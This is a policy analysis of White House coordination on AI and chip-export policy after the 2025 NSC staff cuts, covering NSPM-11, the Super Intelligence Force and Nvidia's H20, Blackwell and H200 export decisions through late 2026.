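NSPM-11 is more surprising, because its subject is national security. One of its main provisions requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, for instance by keeping the ability to switch off a system the military relies on. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it in writing to Kratsios and the national security adviser within 30 days. The adviser can't veto the exception under this provision. The adviser reviews the joint risk strategy before publication, along with Kratsios, the budget director and the National Cyber Director. Standard methods for testing military AI go only to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director.

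The one task in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that Rubio leads comes to him as Secretary of State. He must develop a strategy for working with allies against threats from foreign AI and for sharing intelligence findings with them. (The memorandum also called for a classified annex by early September 2026, which could have given the adviser more to do.)

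NSPM-11 replaced President Biden's October 2024 memorandum. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds "more continuity than change", especially in the rule that human commanders answer for how the military uses AI. In the same piece, Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees a real shift in testing. Biden's framework relied on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, to test the most advanced models. Under NSPM-11, the national security agencies build their own means of testing. This change should in principle have made the NSC more important, because more of the work now falls to the agencies it exists to coordinate.

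An office can have power over AI policy even when presidential directives assign it few tasks. NSPM-11 gives Commerce no tasks and the June order barely mentions it, yet within weeks Lutnick was restricting the export of an AI model under powers his department already had. The national security adviser can likewise call a meeting without new instructions, because Trump's January 2025 memorandum on the NSC already provides for the committees. The documents show whom Trump made responsible for each task, but there is little public evidence on whether Rubio or his deputies used the committees to bring those people together.

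### Was anyone coordinating?

The events of spring 2026 can look like the direct result of an NSC too weak to do its job. Two senior officials fought for weeks over who was in charge, the White House had to correct its own economic adviser, and an order nearly ready for signature collapsed because of an outsider's intervention. An industry source told Axios that companies needed clarity about the next breakthrough because "this isn't a process we want to recreate on the fly". A working NSC committee would have given companies a standing process. It could also have learned early, rather than on the day of the ceremony, that Sacks and the technology companies objected to the draft.

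But some of these problems had older or different causes. The White House job of coordinating cyber policy dates from George W. Bush's presidency, and Trump's first administration abolished it in 2018, seven years before the cuts. Congress later recreated the job in a separate office and gave the director few powers of his own. Frazier explains that the director's influence depends on closeness to the president. Cairncross had a staff of about 85 and, by his own account, no technical background in cybersecurity. A larger NSC staff might have helped him or joined the quarrel, but it could not have stopped Sacks from talking to Trump.

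There is also a good case that Trump simply preferred other coordinators. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Wiles as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the eight months it grappled with the new models, and says she coordinated the departments involved, which is close to the national security adviser's job. In June Axios reported that Wiles was not usually involved in day-to-day AI policy, so her role may have grown over the summer, or she may have stepped in only for the large disputes. Either way, she had Trump's trust, and unlike Rubio she didn't run a department with its own interests in the outcome. The government also acted fairly quickly. Bessent met the banks within a day, and Trump signed the order about two months after Anthropic's announcement, with deadlines of 30 and 60 days for most of its tasks.

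This second reading better fits the evidence about who had the power. CSIS objected that the order put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse, when much of the government's cyber expertise is elsewhere, and gave a political strategist a say over the testing of models. But in criticizing Trump's choice of coordinators, CSIS conceded that he had appointed some.

Relying on a few trusted people proved a weakness when they left. Sacks had moved to his advisory role by the spring. His colleague Sriram Krishnan and Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, were preparing to leave in June. By late 2026 Wiles was no longer chief of staff, and The Information reported that the White House was trying to fill a "void" in AI and cyber policy. An NSC directorate also loses people often, but it has files, other staff who know what the last person was doing, and a permanent place in the policy process.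 Wiles's authority over AI came from her standing with Trump, so a successor would not automatically have it.

### Jay Clayton takes over

Trump had started to build a more formal structure before Wiles left. On 29 September 2026 he brought technology executives to the White House to sign a voluntary agreement on the safety of advanced AI, which the administration had begun to call "super intelligence". Days later he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026). *美国国家情报总监出任白宫AI事务主管* (欧, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, lists Vance, Hegseth, Bessent and Wiles as members. Rubio is not on that list, though it may be incomplete.

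The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it asked the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks co-chairs, for a report on the risks of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of the models themselves. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government of breaches and other incidents.

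Like an NSC committee, the new body brings cabinet members together, divides up the work and must produce something by a set date. Its creation suggests that the White House saw a gap in coordination after the spring, and that Trump chose to fill it outside the NSC even though he had formally appointed Rubio as national security adviser only weeks earlier.

*Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 November that Clayton would also run the National Cyber Director's office while Kirsten Davies, Trump's choice for the post, sought Senate confirmation. Clayton thus has three jobs. He also has the same kind of conflict of interest as Rubio, because NSPM-11 makes the intelligence director one of the main producers of AI policy, with a role in setting the risk strategy, buying models and analysing foreign systems.

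## China policy and chip exports after the cuts

Ivan Kanapathy, the NSC senior director for Asia, lost his whole team in the May 2025 cut. Loomer had also tried to have him removed, according to a Financial Times account that the Taipei Times relayed. He is a retired Marine officer who studied Mandarin, served as a military attaché in Taiwan and worked on China for the NSC in Trump's first term, so the White House kept some expertise. But when he took the post, his old consulting firm, Beacon Global Strategies (2025), described the role as "interagency policy coordinator", which is a hard job to do without staff.

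Kanapathy soon got some of his team back, and he appears to still hold the post. Reuters did not mention the Asia job in its account of the June 2026 reshuffle, and no successor has been reported, although a senior director can leave with little press coverage.

Another specialist, Landon Heid, was Trump's nominee for the Commerce Department job that oversees export licensing. The White House withdrew the nomination while Heid was working at the NSC. His case makes it harder to count the experts lost, because the NSC had someone who knew export controls while Commerce went without the official it had been waiting for.

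### The State Department's own cuts

Axios reported at the time that the 2025 restructuring was meant to transfer many of the NSC's powers to the State and Defense departments. Two months later the State Department, also under Rubio, closed its Office of Multilateral Affairs, which handled relations with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and coordinated the diplomatic response to China's claims in the South China Sea. The department announced the layoffs while Rubio was flying home from a trip to Malaysia that the office's staff had just helped him prepare for, according to NHPR's *State Dept. cuts China experts as administration says countering Beijing top priority* (2025).

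The department said other offices would take over the essential work. A fired officer told NPR that nobody had arranged a handover, even though the department had notified Congress of the planned closure in May. The dismissed staff were civil servants, who tend to stay in one subject for years, while foreign service officers change posts every two or three years. Gregory Poling, who runs a maritime research programme at CSIS, said the department could not simply take a replacement from an unrelated bureau.

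None of these officers worked on chips, so their removal is weak evidence about export controls. It is more relevant to the idea that the departments could take over the NSC's work, because the White House and the State Department lost South China Sea specialists within about two months of each other.

The State Department later filled its senior Asia posts. Michael DeSombre, a corporate lawyer and former ambassador to Thailand, was sworn in as head of the Asia bureau on 10 October 2025, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Michael George DeSombre*. A year later, Robert Palladino took over the offices that coordinate policy on China and Taiwan. His appointment came amid growing criticism in Washington of Trump's conciliatory line towards Beijing, according to Intelligence Online's *Un diplomate "America First" promu à la tête du bureau Chine* (2026).

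### How an export decision normally moves

Most licence applications never reach the NSC. Under an order that President Clinton signed in 1995, Commerce sends an application to the State, Defense and Energy departments, which have 30 days to give their views. If they disagree, a committee of officials takes the case. A department that loses there can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to cabinet secretaries and finally to the president. Commerce chairs all three bodies below the president, and Trump nominated Heid for the job that includes chairing the assistant secretaries' panel.

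The NSC staff matters more when the government changes the export rules, for example by deciding that a chip needs a licence or that the Commerce Department should stop refusing licences for it. Such a change affects thousands of sales and often a negotiation with Beijing. The decisions below were all rule changes concerning Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips.

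### The H20: barred, allowed and then charged for

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay under the Biden administration's 2023 limits on computing power. In April 2025 Commerce told the company it would need a licence to sell the chip there, which in practice stopped the sales. This came within two weeks of Feith's firing, so the government could evidently still tighten an export control without the NSC's chief technology official. But officials had been discussing limits on the H20 since the start of the year, and Feith may have done part of the work before he left. Waltz was still national security adviser at the time, and the May cut was six weeks away.

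In July the administration reversed itself and said it would grant licences. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied Trump in person. Commerce Secretary Lutnick tied the change to a trade arrangement under which China would supply rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need for cars and weapons. He also argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States should want Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

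In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent and that Huang had bargained him down. By that account, the president negotiated the terms directly with the head of the company seeking the licences. Rubio had been acting national security adviser for three months by then, but neither he nor the NSC staff had any visible part in the reversal or the payment.

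The payment raised an obvious legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids the government to charge a fee for handling a licence application. An NSC legal adviser would normally raise such a point early, but the White House had merged that post into the Counsel's Office a few months before. The Counsel's lawyers may well have raised it anyway and been overruled. Still, of the three chip decisions, this one looks most like one that the president arranged and officials then had to justify.

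### Blackwell and the Busan summit

Blackwell is Nvidia's newer generation of chips, far more capable than the H20. Huang wanted permission to sell a version of it in China, and Trump planned to raise the request with President Xi Jinping when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China* that Rubio and other top officials told Trump the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centres. Lutnick and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, also opposed them. With nearly all his senior advisers against the sales, Trump did not raise the request at the meeting.

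This is the clearest known case of Rubio influencing a chip decision. It is less clear whether he spoke as Secretary of State or as national security adviser, but the difference hardly mattered at Busan, because Huang was urging Trump directly to approve the sale and the cabinet was almost unanimous.

Wei and colleagues report that the issue became urgent shortly before the two presidents met. A committee that had worked through the Blackwell question in September could have given Trump a settled recommendation before he left Washington. Instead, his advisers had to talk him out of the idea on the eve of the summit. They succeeded, and the Journal's sources, who were current and former officials, may have been pleased to report it.

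Rubio and his colleagues had kept Blackwell chips out of the talks at Busan, but Trump did make a concession on other export controls. Under a one-year truce, Washington suspended its Affiliates Rule and Beijing suspended a package of controls on rare earths, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The Affiliates Rule, which Commerce had issued only a month earlier, extended American restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

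### The H200 decision

Less than six weeks later, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is from the generation before Blackwell but is much more powerful than the H20, and companies use it to train and run advanced AI models.

Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) gives the best available account of the reasoning. A person familiar with the deliberations said Trump had concluded that the risk was fairly low because Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, already offered AI systems that performed about as well. Officials had weighed options ranging from allowing no AI chip exports to China to allowing all of them, in order to flood the market and overwhelm Huawei. They had also considered the views of "national security hawks in Washington".

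That description resembles the options paper an NSC committee is supposed to produce, but it comes from one anonymous person. The officials who weighed the options could have been NSC staff, Commerce staff or a few people in the Oval Office, and the hawks may not have been in the government. Rubio's advice on the H200 is not publicly known. He had argued against a stronger chip in October, and he may have accepted the older H200 as a compromise or lost the argument.

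The administration's case for the sales was stronger than critics tended to acknowledge. If Chinese companies can buy good Nvidia chips, they have less reason to buy Huawei's, which leaves Huawei with less money and fewer customers to help it improve. A total ban would protect Huawei from that competition at home. Buying Nvidia chips also keeps Chinese engineers writing software for Nvidia's system, which makes switching later expensive. The main objection is that China's AI developers are short of computing power now, so each H200 helps them immediately, while any damage to Huawei would take years to appear.

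Commerce put the decision into a formal rule in January 2026. It began to review H200 applications one by one, subject to security conditions, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The government also took a larger share than it had from the H20. It put a 25 percent tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan, where they are made, to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The government apparently chose an import tariff this time to avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

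### Did the chips arrive?

By July 2026 Washington had licensed a wider group of Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chip, but deliveries were still negligible, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. This was in large part because China, which wanted its companies to depend less on American technology, had restricted imports of the chip.

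The first H200 deliveries went to Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, after Beijing loosened its block, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips in August, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Many went to Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them.

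In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong and that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Washington had approved ten buyers by then. Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be only $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of the price of an H200. At an assumed price of $25,000, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, close to what ten companies would have if each received 10,000. Nvidia had therefore probably not counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sales in that quarter, or the estimate of the stock is too high.

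On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before. As of early December 2026, American policy still allowed H200 sales in principle, but Nvidia was not delivering any.

### The rule of November 2026

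Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced chips can often rent them over the internet from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. On 15 November, two days before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the controls by announcing a rule against this. The NSC had an unexpected part in the rule, which BIS (2026) described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC.

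The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips going into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The law firm said some provisions were generally expected, while others were a surprise and would affect a wide range of industries.

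Commerce normally writes its own export rules, so it is unusual for the department to announce that others wrote one. The bureau may have wanted to credit the NSC, or to make clear to exporters that the NSC was responsible. The wording is the strongest public evidence that the NSC had real influence over technology policy after the cuts. It also qualifies the impression left by the June documents on AI, which gave the national security adviser very little to do. The announcement does not name the NSC officials involved, and Rubio's part is unknown. He had formally held the post for about two months by then.

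The Wall Street Journal saw the rule as a sign of how the Huang affair was influencing policy, according to the extract in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). But the extract also calls the rule "long-awaited", so the idea predated the scandal, which may have affected only the rule's timing. The rule could also have caused the halt in H200 shipments, but it mainly concerns chips in other countries, and Beijing's refusal to let in the stock from Hong Kong would be reason enough to stop sending more.

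### Did the cuts weaken export controls?

If "weaken" means that the rules became looser, the dates do not fit well. Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, ten days before the big NSC cut, that it would scrap Biden's worldwide licensing system for AI chips. It stopped H20 sales after the removals of January and early April, and the rule of November 2026 tightened controls substantially. Controls on the H20 and H200 did loosen after the cut, but there are other good explanations for both changes: Huang could reach Trump directly, China could withhold rare earths, and Trump wanted an agreement with Xi. ChinaFile noted in September 2026 that the administration had also delayed announcing a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan, which suggests a general preference for calm with Beijing. Trump would still have had that preference with a full China team, though the team could have argued against it.

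Critics have a stronger case about how the government made its decisions. Curlee argues that Trump imposed tariffs of 24 percent on Japan and 25 percent on South Korea without any interagency discussion of their effect on defence cooperation. Japan is one of the few countries that make advanced chip machinery, so Washington needs its help to keep such machines from China. However, Curlee's article does not discuss chip exports, and the tariffs date from April 2025, before the largest cut. The H20 chip is a better example, because the government barred its export, then allowed it and attached a legally doubtful payment, all within about four months.

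The Busan meeting is only limited evidence to the contrary. Rubio, Greer and Lutnick were cabinet-level officials who agreed on a fairly simple question, and they did not need a large staff to tell the president that selling Blackwell chips to China was a bad idea.

The H200 was a harder question because it depended on facts about what Huawei could produce. Bloomberg's source said Huawei already had systems of comparable performance, but the effect of American sales also depends on how many of those systems Huawei can make, and how soon. The fewer it can make, the more the H200 adds to China's computing power. Intelligence analysts, Commerce's engineers and the Pentagon would each have had part of the answer, and a China or technology directorate would normally have compared their estimates before the president decided. Officials may have done this in December 2025, but no public account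 describes such an estimate or identifies who prepared it.
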